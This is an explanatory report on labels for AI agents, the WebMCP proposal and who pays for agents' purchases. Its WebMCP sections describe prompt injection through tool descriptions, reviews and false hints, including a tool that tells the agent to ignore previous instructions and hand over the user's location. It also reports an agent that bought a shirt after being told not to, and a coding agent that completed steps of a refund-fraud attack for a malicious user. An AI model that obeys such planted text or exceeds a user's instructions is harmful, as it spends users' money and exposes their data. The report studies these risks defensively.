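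Enforcement picked up in November 2026. California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, reached a $910,986 settlement with the vehicle maker Polaris (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026). The agency's complaints included ignored browser signals and a "Decline All" button that triggered a Meta tracking pixel when investigators pressed it. The car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million the same month (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines* reports that the clothing company Filson settled for $218,000 on the same day as Hertz, and that both had failed to honour customers' opt-outs.

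These sums may still be too small or too rare to persuade a large company to comply. If a firm puts its chance of a Hertz-sized fine at one in 500 a year, the expected cost is $3,100, and it could easily earn more than that from its visitors' data. Legal fees and bad publicity add to the cost. The recent cases came after Aziz and Wilson's measurements, so their effect on compliance isn't known yet.

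Checking whether a site honoured the signal is becoming easier, at least for visitors. Since January, sites have had to confirm to the user that they did so, according to *GPC Opt Out* (Grigsby, 2026), though Grigsby finds many of the confirmations so confusing that he wonders whether it is deliberate. The site writes the confirmation, so it is another label, and the Polaris button is a reason to test what the site actually does. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a public consultation on further rules for such signals.

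### llms.txt, a guide for language models

The newest label on this list is for AI models. Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, which he updated in August 2026, proposes that sites publish a short text file with a title, a summary and links to their most useful pages, so that an agent doesn't have to dig the information out of menus and advertisements. The flour wholesaler's might look like this:

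```
# Hill Farm Flour
> Wholesale flour for bakeries. Minimum order five sacks.

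## Ordering
- [Price list](/prices.md): Current prices per sack
- [Delivery](/delivery.md): Areas, days and charges
```

Unlike robots.txt, the file contains no access rules. An agent that reads it saves time and tokens, and the wholesaler may get an order.

Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file vary widely with the sample. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found the file on 28 per cent of 137,210 domains whose owners use software from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving search rankings. These owners are unusually likely to try anything that might improve their rankings. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports getting a text file from about 12 per cent of a large random sample of the sites Common Crawl can reach, and cites a figure of roughly 2 per cent from the HTTP Archive's survey for 2025.

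Most website owners who have an llms.txt file probably didn't write it. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, examined 584,107 of the files and found that templates had produced 68 per cent of them. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41 per cent. When a company automatically creates the file for all its customers, the file can spread even if no reader rewards sites for having one, because the customers don't have to do or pay anything.

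Few AI systems read llms.txt files. In Linehan's data, 97 per cent of the files received no requests in May 2026. The AI bots she could identify made about 4,300 requests, or one for every nine files. Coding agents and the services that support them made more of these requests than any other kind of AI bot, and the bots that fetch pages for AI search made barely 200. No AI bot requested an llms.txt file from a site that didn't have one.

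Other tests also found few requests for llms.txt. Something Inc., a marketing agency, describes a trial that placed the file on 83 sites for 12 weeks. OpenAI's crawler fetched llms.txt seven times and robots.txt 3,990 times, while Anthropic's fetched llms.txt nine times and robots.txt 3,120 times. Meta's crawler, however, fetched llms.txt more often than robots.txt. Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?* used data from 6,455 domains running its plugin, which began creating the files in 2025. No bot requested the file on more than a small fraction of the sites it visited.

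Google gives website owners mixed advice about llms.txt. Its search engine ignores the file, but Search Engine Journal notes that Lighthouse, Google's tool for testing web pages, includes it as an optional item in an experimental set of checks for agents. Linehan quotes Google's John Mueller calling llms.txt a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read technical documentation.

Lying in these files gains little yet because they have so few readers, and Common Crawl found little abuse. It classed 102 files as promotional, a category that includes instructions to always recommend the owner's product. Only four files contained a genuine, serious prompt injection (one told the model that it was now a dog), and technically skilled people had added these to make a point or a joke.

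Neglect was a bigger problem. A label that nobody uses can stay wrong unnoticed for a long time. Thirty-two files contained statements barring Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl could read the robots.txt rules for 31 of those sites, and none of them barred the crawler from the whole site.

### A reward is not enough

Schema.org and Global Privacy Control suggest that labels work when readers reward them or the law enforces them, but P3P shows that a reward can persuade people to publish labels without making the labels accurate. Internet Explorer immediately rewarded a favourable P3P label by accepting the site's cookie, and websites published tens of thousands of favourable labels, many of them false. For a label to be accurate, somebody has to be able to check it, or the writer has to lose something if it is wrong.

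Some labels meet that condition without any regulator. Ads.txt is a file in which a publisher lists the companies allowed to sell its advertising space. Aziz and Wilson retrieved a valid one from 31 per cent of the 7,727 sites they tried. Publishers have their own reasons to keep the list correct, since buyers may refuse space from a genuine seller who was left out, which loses the publisher money, and a false entry may let a stranger sell space in the publisher's name. A software company with an llms.txt file is in a similar position, since an error in the file may lead its customers' coding agents to write programs that don't work.

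Safety labels for agents would be more like P3P. Suppose a baker's agent skipped its usual precautions on any page labelled "contains no hidden instructions". An attacker would gain more from that label than an honest wholesaler would, and could easily copy it. The agent could check the claim only by inspecting the page for hidden instructions, so the label would save it no work.

A label that makes the agent more careful is easier to believe. If a forum marks a passage as written by strangers, the agent can distrust it, and an attacker gains little by adding the mark to his own text. But the agent can't treat unmarked text as safe, because attackers will leave the mark off, and so will site owners who have never heard of it.

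## WebMCP and websites built for agents

Website owners can go beyond descriptive labels and give agents their own controls, so that an agent can order flour or book a table without searching for the right button on a page made for people. Google, OpenAI and Shopify support WebMCP, the leading proposal of this kind. It should make agents more reliable, but it does much less to protect them from attackers.

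### The case for a separate interface

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have been adapting agents to interfaces that suit them badly. A screenshot leaves out hidden content, such as the options in a closed menu. The page's full structure includes those options, but it also includes a lot of detail needed only to draw the page, and it can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading that much at each of 20 steps would cost $40. A website's own API is more compact, but it usually offers fewer actions than the pages do, and an agent that calls it with a key that grants broad access can bypass password prompts and two-factor checks.

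Lù and colleagues therefore proposed a third way for agents to use websites, the agentic web interface, which would be designed for agents from the start. They deliberately offered six principles rather than a prototype.

1. Standardised: the same structure and actions work across websites.
2. Human-centric: users keep their privacy and control, and can pause an agent or change its task.
3. Safe: the interface guards against malicious agents, malicious content and catastrophic mistakes.
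4. Optimally represented: the agent receives what it needs for the task and nothing else.
5. Efficient to host: agents' visits don't raise the owner's computing costs.
6. Developer-friendly: the interface fits the software the website already runs on.

To put the "human-centric" and "safe" principles into practice, Lù and colleagues suggest that websites keep access lists specifically for agents and require the user's confirmation before an agent does something destructive, such as deleting an account. A password manager could supply a card number without revealing it to the agent.

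They also suggest a queue that caps the number of agents on a site at once. This would keep the site fast for human customers, which would give owners a reason to build the interface. But the queue and the access lists work only if agents can't get in another way, and an agent blocked from the interface can still open the ordinary page and click through it.

### A table for six

WebMCP comes from a group at the W3C, the consortium behind the accessibility guidelines. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* describes it as a proposed standard for offering structured tools to agents. The tools have the same form as those in the Model Context Protocol, but their code runs in the page the user has open.

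Suppose the baker asks the agent in her browser to book a table for six at Rosa's, a restaurant where she has an account, at 7.30 in the evening on Friday 11 December. The restaurant's page might contain this code:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "bookTable",
  description: "Reserve a table at Rosa's.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      date:   { type: "string", format: "date" },
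      time:   { type: "string" },
      guests: { type: "integer", minimum: 1, maximum: 8 }
    },
    required: ["date", "time", "guests"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => reserve(input)
});
```

The input schema declares the form of each value, as in any typed interface. An unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, divides what follows into five steps.

1. The page registers the tool with the browser when it loads.
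2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers, and receives their names, descriptions and schemas.
3. The model writes a call to `bookTable` with the date `2026-12-11`, the time `19:30` and 6 guests.
4. The browser passes the call to the page, which runs the restaurant's `reserve` function in the baker's logged-in session. Rosa's already has her name and phone number.
5. The function returns a result, such as a booking reference, and the agent reports it to her.

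The baker can watch all this on the page. Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the tools exist only while the page is open. WebMCP therefore doesn't help an agent find a restaurant.

### The same booking by screen

Without the tool, the agent needs several steps and can make a mistake at each one. It takes a screenshot, looks for the calendar, clicks on the 11th, and takes another screenshot to check. It opens the menu for the number of guests and takes a third screenshot to see the options. It then looks for 7.30 in a grid of times, which may be showing lunchtime slots. Finally, it presses "Reserve".

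| Possible error | By screen | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the wrong day because a banner moved the page | Yes | No |
| Missing an option in a closed menu | Yes | No |
| Typing 11/12 into a form that expects the month first | Yes | No, because the schema fixes the format |
| Pressing "Reserve" twice because nothing seemed to happen | Yes | Less likely, because the tool returns a result |
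| Misunderstanding "next Friday" | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying an instruction planted in a review | Yes | Yes |

The tool prevents most errors in finding and working the controls, but the agent can still submit a valid booking for the wrong Friday. Rosa's developer can introduce errors too. The schema above accepts any text as a time, so the restaurant's code still has to reject "half seven". If the connection drops before the result arrives, the agent may call the tool again, and Rosa's will hold two tables unless its code detects the duplicate.

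WebMCP also leaves out part of what Lù and colleagues wanted, because it standardises how a page declares a tool but not the tools themselves. Another restaurant might call its tool `reserve` and ask for "covers" instead of guests. Lù and colleagues criticised the Model Context Protocol for the same freedom, noting that a tool for fetching a file could need different inputs on two code-hosting services. Models can usually work out what "covers" means, but they have to read descriptions that each site writes for itself, which is a drawback for security.

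### Measured gains

The best published measurements come from VOIX, an earlier design presented in *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025). VOIX adds two HTML elements: `<tool>` declares an action, and `<context>` gives the agent information about the page's current state. At a three-day hackathon, 16 people with varying web development experience used them to build six working applications. The researchers then timed 11 tasks on three of these applications, comparing VOIX with Perplexity's Comet browser and with an agent built on BrowserGym, a research framework. These are four of the tasks.

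| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a triangle by 90° | 1.1 s | 89.1 s | Failed |
| Create a week's workout plan | 14.4 s | 229.5 s | 1,271 s |
| Start day 1 of the plan | 1.1 s | Failed | 26.3 s |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 6.9 s |

VOIX completed all 11 tasks, while Comet failed one and BrowserGym failed two. On tasks that another system also completed, VOIX was between 3 and 88 times as fast. The test favoured VOIX because the applications had been built around its tools. On an ordinary website, an agent will often need to do something that nobody wrote a tool for, and it then has to use the screen instead. Schultze and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues, who found that agents with both a browser and APIs did better than agents with only a browser, and that the gain depended heavily on the quality of the APIs.

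Cost savings can be large too. *webMCP* (2025), a separate project from the W3C draft of the same name, added structured metadata to pages. This cut the tokens an agent needed by 67.6 per cent on average and the cost of a test from 1.10 cents to 0.51. The quality score slipped from 98.8 to 97.9 per cent, and simple logins took about 20 per cent longer. The results are encouraging for structured interfaces in general, but they don't come from tests of the W3C's design.

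None of these comparisons tested whether an attacker could hijack the agent. VOIX has a privacy advantage in principle, because the website never sees the user's conversation and the agent receives only the information the site has declared, provided the agent's software ignores the rest of the page.

### Planted instructions in a tool

Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an appointment-booking demonstration, presents tools as "more secure" than reading the page, which it calls vulnerable to prompt injection. Google's advice to agent builders (Chrome for Developers, 2026) is more careful, and lists two ways tools can carry planted instructions. A hostile website can hide them in a tool's name, parameters or description. A trustworthy website can pass them on in a tool's output, for example in a customer's comment.

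*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a presentation to the W3C by Huang (2025) of Microsoft, gives an example of the hostile kind. A tool called `get_weather` carries extra text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and provide the user's location. Huang assumed that agents might know the user's browsing history and even payment details. A tool can then request more information than it needs. If Rosa's made a date of birth compulsory in its schema, a helpful agent might supply it.

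Suppose Rosa's offers a `getReviews` tool, and a customer's review contains an instruction to cancel all upcoming bookings. The text reaches the model whether the agent reads the page or calls the tool, and the schema can't keep the instruction out, because a review has to be text.

### Isolation, permissions and consent

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the site's address. Chrome for Developers (2026) says in its security advice that other origins can't see or call a page's tools by default, even when one site is embedded in the other. Another website open in the baker's browser therefore can't call `bookTable` directly unless Rosa's lists that site's address in an option called `exposedTo`, as it might for a partner.

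Isolation doesn't stop that website from getting the agent to make the call if the agent can work on both sites. Chrome advises agent builders to restrict each task to relevant websites. That would help the baker, whose agent has no reason to read a stranger's blog while booking dinner, but it wouldn't help with a planted review on Rosa's own site.

Isolation also offers little protection from code that Rosa's allows on its site. Websites load scripts from advertisers, analytics firms and others, and the browser treats what those scripts add to the page as the site's own. The median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties, according to a count cited in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026). *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a third-party script changes the tools an agent sees during a session.

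A site can switch WebMCP off with one line in the settings its server sends. The baker has less control. The tool runs with her login instead of a token limited to bookings, so only the restaurant's code limits what it can do to her account. According to Chrome's advice, ways to manage consent were still being discussed in September. The draft includes a function that lets a tool pause and ask the user something, but Nabors found that the draft didn't yet define how the function should work.

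Even a well-designed set of tools doesn't confine an agent that can also control the screen. If Rosa's offers a tool for booking but none for deleting an account, the agent can still click the "Delete account" button. The tools would limit the agent only if its builder switched off screen control on sites that offer them.

### Three hints

Chrome's advice describes three hints that a website can attach to a tool. They are advisory, like the lines in robots.txt. The site writes them, and the agent has to decide what to do about them.

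| Hint | Intended use | If a careless site omits it | What a hostile site can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing, so the agent can skip confirmation | The baker gets an unnecessary question | Attach it to a tool that places an order |
| `consequentialHint` | The action is serious or hard to undo, so the agent or browser can ask first | The agent may act without asking | Leave it off |
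| `untrustedContentHint` | The output includes text from strangers | The agent may trust a planted review | Leave it off |

A false `readOnlyHint` is the most useful false hint to an attacker because it makes the agent less careful, much as a false privacy label once got cookies past Internet Explorer. Chrome advises agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hint clearly indicates otherwise. This is a good default for careless sites, where a missing hint only means one extra click for the baker, but it doesn't protect against a hostile site, which will supply the false hint.

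The agent can't infer anything from the absence of the other two hints, such as a forum's mark on text written by strangers. Iqbal describes how much one omission can matter in a related defence, Untrusted Content Masking, in which the site's owner or a model marks the parts of a page that strangers wrote. A single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0 to 6 per cent. The rate was 8 per cent for a defence that relied on the wording of the model's prompt, so one mistake removed most of the advantage of masking over prompting.

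A site can mislead an agent without being hostile. A recurring example in the draft's discussions of risk is a shopping tool called `finalizeCart`. An agent could reasonably assume that it shows the final total, but it buys everything in the cart. The group warned in its own document that there is no guarantee a tool will do what it is declared to do. Jones (2025) quoted that warning on a W3C security list and asked for a separate layer to compare a tool's declared intent with the result. Otherwise, he wrote, an agent could order goods on his credit card and leave him with the bill.

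A browser could make `consequentialHint` more effective by always showing a confirmation when a tool carries it, regardless of the model's output. The baker would then have a reliable safeguard at any restaurant that used the hint honestly. At the others, the model would still have to judge from the tool's name and description whether to stop and ask her, and the attacker is trying to corrupt that judgement.

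### Dishonest customers

WebMCP also exposes the restaurant to its customers' agents. A short list of typed tools might protect a website from attack by limiting what an attacker can send to its server. Yang and Hu (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, tested this with 44 known flaws in 12 families of web applications, such as online shops and blogging software. They built agent interfaces from the applications' legitimate uses, without looking at the flaws. Then they had an agent carry out attacks for a malicious user and checked the server to see whether each one worked.

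The paper compares three designs. The first gave the agent a tool for each documented operation of the server. The second, which is the closest to WebMCP, gave it a tool for each everyday task. The third accepted only requests in ordinary language, and a separate model on the server translated each request into one of a fixed set of operations.

| Design | Flaws still exploitable | Ordinary tasks supported | Attempts at ordinary tasks completed |
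|---|---|---|---|
| A tool per operation | 42 of 44 | 46 of 50 | 89% |
| A tool per task | 40 of 44 | 42 of 50 | 82% |
| Requests in ordinary language | 17 of 44 | 23 of 50 | 41% |

The most restrictive design stopped more than half of the attacks, but it also lost more than half of the useful tasks. Some of its protection came from restricting inputs rather than removing tasks. Yang and Hu compared the designs on the 21 tasks that all three supported, which were related to 17 of the flaws. Attackers could exploit 16 of those flaws through the first design, 15 through the second and 9 through the third. In most of the cases that only the third design stopped, the attack text didn't match any value the server would accept. A restaurant could do the same by accepting only a number of guests and a choice of times, with no free-text box for special requests, but fewer customers would then tell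 it about nut allergies.

The choice of agent made little difference. With a tool per task, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build each exploited between 38 and 40 of the 44 flaws, and none of the differences came from an agent refusing. In one case, Claude Code supplied the missing steps in an attack on a test shop, where a flaw let customers claim a refund without sending anything back. The attacker asked only for the last step, which wouldn't have worked by itself, but the agent first looked up the order and started the return, and the refund went through.

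These percentages are strong evidence that Rosa's can't leave security to the tool's schema or the customer's agent. Its server still has to check, for every call, whose booking it is and whether the rules allow the change. The percentages don't estimate the danger on real websites, because Yang and Hu chose the flaws and wrote the interfaces. They also excluded prompt injection, so the results apply to a restaurant with a dishonest customer but not to the baker with a planted review.

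### A draft with powerful supporters

WebMCP is at an early stage. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, the draft specification, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C Standards Track. Its editors work for Microsoft and Google. Anyone can join the discussions, and people from Meta, PayPal, Huawei and NVIDIA have joined.

Independent review is well behind the software. In W3C's *11 webmachinelearning minutes* (2025), Huang estimated that the group was 70 to 80 per cent done identifying threats. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) shows that eight months later, the W3C's privacy reviewers and its Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, had not yet responded officially. Another participant had only recently shared a draft of the threat model.

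Companies have been adopting WebMCP. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* reports that Chrome's trial gave websites their first chance to test it on real visitors. In an origin trial, websites sign up to use an experimental browser feature for a limited time. Nabors reports that this one runs through Chrome 156. By 5 November, according to the unofficial guide, Edge also had a trial, Brave had an experimental version and ChatGPT's desktop application supported WebMCP tools. The makers of Firefox and Safari had not settled their positions.

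*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were adding WebMCP to live products in August. OpenAI also ran a competition with partners to encourage developers to adopt it. The companies have commercial reasons to support WebMCP. OpenAI and Google want people to use the web through their agents, and Shopify's customers are merchants who want orders from any source. Amazon, which sells advertising on its own pages, has been trying to keep other companies' agents out.

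There is no public count of websites that offer WebMCP tools, but the number could grow quickly because a company like Shopify can add tools for many merchants at once, just as Wix created llms.txt files for its customers. At the August meeting, participants were still discussing how a site could tell whether its tools worked well and whether users got what they wanted. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group published notes, which don't represent a consensus, warning that the momentum of early software could make the present design effectively permanent. Developers have already had to adapt to several changes in the draft, and further changes become harder to make as more sites depend on it.

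### The work on each website

Google and the W3C group can write the standard, but somebody at each website has to choose the tools, describe them and connect them to the site's code. Nabors says this may take only a few extra attributes on a site with well-made forms. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP* advises developers to run every call through their existing controls, so Rosa's tool should run the same checks as its booking form. Search Engine Journal argues that Chrome's guidance makes websites responsible for security too, since they decide which other sites may use their tools and which hints to attach.

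Developers have to maintain the tools after launch. If Rosa's starts asking for a deposit and updates its form but forgets the tool, agents will make bookings that the restaurant then cancels. Schultze and colleagues expected this to be a particular problem on large, old websites. They also found that developers learned the technique quickly but had trouble deciding which tools to write. A tool that presses one button saves the agent little time, while a tool that plans a whole birthday dinner fails when a customer wants something the developer hadn't thought of.

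### Restaurants without tools

Most website owners may never do this work, so agents will still need protection on ordinary pages. Iqbal argues against relying on websites because they adopt even established security measures slowly and incompletely. His system, INTACT, runs outside the website. For each element of a page, such as a heading, link or button, it records which company's script created or changed the element and what the element can do. It then shows the model one element at a time. The model can propose an action only on that element, and the agent software rejects any action the element doesn't support.

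At Rosa's, the model would read the planted review without seeing the "Cancel booking" button. It might believe the review completely, but it couldn't cancel the booking through a paragraph of text. If a third-party element did support cancellation, INTACT would ask the baker before going ahead.

Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real web pages. With a conventional agent that read the whole page, 73.1 per cent of the attacks got through the model's planning. With INTACT, which reads page elements separately, 12.8 per cent got through, and each could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Reading elements separately disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks and took more time.

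INTACT assumes that the website itself is honest, so it wouldn't protect the baker from a fake restaurant. It also adds to the approval requests that she may stop reading. Many restaurants take bookings through another company's form embedded in the page, and INTACT requires her approval to use such a form even when it's genuine.

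## Payment systems and liability for an agent's purchase

The companies behind WebMCP can't make a restaurant write its tools carefully, because they have no contract with it. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have contracts, usually through banks, with every shop that takes their cards, so they can decide who bears a loss. About ten years ago they used this power to get American shops to replace their card terminals.

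### The chip card rule

American payment cards used to store their details only on a magnetic stripe, which a thief could copy onto a blank card. A chip card produces a new code for each purchase, so a stolen code cannot be used again. In many countries, governments pushed banks and shops to adopt chips. In the United States, the card networks led the change. They announced in 2011 and 2012 that a new rule on counterfeit cards would apply in shops from 1 October 2015.

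Suppose a thief copies the stripe on a customer's card and uses the copy to buy a $600 television. The customer reports the fraud and gets her money back. Her bank then either absorbs the $600 or recovers it from the shop through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains how the rule divides the losses.

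| Had the bank issued a chip card? | Had the shop installed a chip terminal? | Who loses the $600? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The bank |
| No | Yes | The bank |
| Yes | No | The shop |
| Yes | Yes | The bank, though the chip should prevent most such fraud |

Before October 2015 the bank generally paid in all four cases, so the rule changed who paid only in the third row. A bank could now pass the loss to shops with old terminals by issuing chip cards, and a shop could avoid that loss by buying a new terminal.

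A merchant could calculate whether a chip terminal was worth buying. In the rule's first year, merchants lost a little over 9 cents per $100 on stripe purchases without a PIN, and about 0.02 cents per $100 on chip purchases. A bakery that took $200,000 a year in such stripe purchases could expect to lose about $180 a year. Terminals cost between $100 and $600 each (Figliola, 2015, *The EMV Chip Card Transition*), so a new one would pay for itself in between seven months and a little over three years.

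Figliola cites forecasts of $6 billion to $8 billion for the whole switch to chip cards, with merchants paying about three-quarters. The retailer Target alone expected to spend about $100 million. Some smaller shops bought terminals but remained liable while they waited for the certification they needed to accept chips. Visa later stopped banks from charging back counterfeit purchases under $25, which gave these shops some relief.

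### More chips, and more fraud online

The rule spread the technology. Chip purchases rose from less than 5 per cent of in-person card spending in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022 for credit and ordinary debit cards, according to the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank. The accessibility campaign achieved nothing comparable in a similar time.

The effect on fraud is less clear. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report that counterfeit card fraud fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016. All in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion over the same year. But remote fraud, which is mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased.

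Online shopping was growing quickly anyway, which may explain why criminals seem to have moved online. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no surge in debit card fraud after the change. On the debit networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, remote fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, then by less than 2 cents more by 2017.

The fall in counterfeiting didn't last on those networks either. The Kansas City Fed puts counterfeit debit fraud there at 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015, 6.6 cents in 2017 and 9.1 cents in 2021. One likely reason is that American cards still have a magnetic stripe. A criminal can deliberately damage the chip on a counterfeit card, and the terminal may then read the stripe instead.

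The liability rule also gave banks little reason to require PINs, which protect a card after someone steals it. On the same networks, fraud with lost or stolen debit cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021. Counterfeit fraud did fall from 3.2 to 1.7 cents on the debit networks that traditionally use PINs.

Merchants now bear a larger share of the losses from debit card fraud at large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*.

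| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Banks | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% |

The Federal Reserve attributes much of the merchants' increase to the growth of online shopping, where merchants usually pay for fraud, so the chip rule isn't the main cause. Hayashi found no change in consumer protection between 2011 and 2021 that would explain the cardholders' increase, and suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds or customers slower to report fraud.

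### Why the networks could do it

A few companies wrote the chip rule and applied it through contracts that banks and shops had already signed. Nobody has such contracts with the owners of millions of websites. Losses from card fraud can also be measured in dollars, and banks could already recover those losses through chargebacks.

The rule also depended on whether the shop could read a chip, which was easy to check. When an agent buys the wrong shoes, the bank needs to know what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could check this, since a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

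### A signed order for shoes

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to record the customer's wishes in a form that shops and banks can check. According to Chargeflow's guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), Google introduced AP2 in 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Chargeflow sells merchants help with chargebacks.

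AP2 uses mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. The first version had separate mandates for the customer's intent, the basket and the payment. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the customer is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. A customer who won't be present for the purchase can sign "open" versions that contain limits instead of a finished order.

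Suppose a nurse in Ohio asks her agent to buy black non-slip shoes in size 8 for under $100 while she is at work. The order would go roughly as follows, based on a description by the payments company Eco.

1. Intent: the nurse signs the open mandates before her shift. They list the shops and items she will accept and set a limit of $100.
2. Basket: the agent finds a pair for $89, and the shop creates a checkout with the exact shoes, size and total.
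3. Payment: the agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her card details, and to the card network if there is one. If they accept it, the agent receives a credential for the payment.
4. Completion: the agent gives the shop the credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop confirms that the basket matches the one it created, then takes the money. Receipts record both the order and the payment.

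If the nurse is available when the agent finds the shoes, she can sign the finished basket instead. The two methods catch different errors.

| What goes wrong | She signed limits in advance | She signs the finished basket |
|---|---|---|
| The shoes cost $140 | The payment check should reject the order | She can see the price |
| A planted instruction sends the agent to a shop she didn't list | The check on the shop should reject the order | She can see the shop's name |
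| The agent chooses size 6 | The check works only if her mandate included the size | She can see the size |
| The agent wrote $1,000 instead of $100 in the mandate | She has to notice before signing | She can see the price |
| A fake review persuades the agent to buy a poor pair for $95 | Nothing stops the order | She probably won't know |
| The shop sends an empty box | Nothing stops the order, but the receipts help her dispute it | The same |

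Mandates work well for limits on price, shop and size, which software can check exactly. They do little to stop someone from manipulating the agent's choice within those limits. They also depend on somebody correctly translating the nurse's sentence into limits. Agent builders face the same difficulty when they turn a user's request into a formal policy.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. Luitel thinks AP2 doesn't help here. That is too pessimistic if the shop insists on a mandate, because the customer never signed one and the shop would refuse the sale. But Luitel is right if the shop also accepts her saved card, or if she signed a broad clothing mandate last month. Her instruction not to buy would then exist only in her chat with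 the agent, where neither the shop nor the bank could check it.

### Identifying the agent

The card networks also want to know which agent is buying. In October 2025 Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. The agent signs its messages to a shop, and each signature works only for that shop and for a limited time. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens, substitute numbers that hide the real card details. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a record developed with Google that links the customer's identity and instructions to what the agent did.

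Like Web Bot Auth, these schemes only identify the agent, so a registered agent misled by the fake shoe review would still pass the check. But they let a network remove an operator whose agents keep causing disputes.

Most of these schemes are new and have handled few purchases. Visa reported only hundreds of real agent purchases in pilots by December 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express on 13 November 2026, initially for American subscribers to its Pro plan. Customers must approve every payment with a biometric check such as a face scan, so the nurse couldn't yet use it to buy shoes during her shift. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date.

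### Who pays for the wrong shoes

According to Chargeflow, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom in November 2026 was written for agents' purchases. Shops and banks have to apply older rules, and the result depends on how the customer paid.

Visa has taken the firmest position. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates its framework for agent payments to 18 April. Chargeflow reports that the 24 October edition of Visa's rules makes cardholders responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a company whose agents make payments. In return, the provider may act only on the criteria the cardholder set, and order confirmations must stay available for at least 120 days. Visa added no new dispute procedure, and its rules can't remove consumers' legal rights.

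Those rights are uncertain for American debit cards. If a thief uses the nurse's card and she tells the bank within two business days, she loses at most $50. But if she lends the card to a friend who spends too much, she is liable for everything the friend spends until she tells the bank that the friend may no longer use it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, applies similar reasoning to agents. Under that view, once she has given the agent her credentials, the law presumes that she authorised its payments, even if it pays $140 for shoes she wanted for under $100.

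Other readers of the law are less sure. Chargeflow points out that regulators haven't decided whether software counts as a person to whom the cardholder lent her card. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns banks that they may have to pay for agents' mistakes, because the same law makes banks liable for unauthorised transfers and other errors.

Credit cards give her a better chance of getting her money back. An agent that appears to have her permission may still count as authorised, but according to Goodwin, she can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, the shop then usually pays, unless it wins the dispute or an authenticated payment has moved the liability for fraud to the bank.

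British banks usually bear the loss on an unauthorised payment unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A payment is authorised if the customer consented in the way she and the bank had agreed, so they could dispute whether her consent covered the $140 shoes her agent bought. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) identifies this as one of several places where payment law assumes a human decision-maker. The Treasury asked for views on changing the rules, but had published no response by mid-November.

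The European Commission proposed rules for shopping agents on 11 November. Customers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. Whichever setting they chose, an agent's provider would have to disclose any payment it received for proposing a purchase and get the customer's confirmation. This would help when an agent steers customers towards a shop that pays its provider, but not when an agent relies on a fake review. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the proposal.

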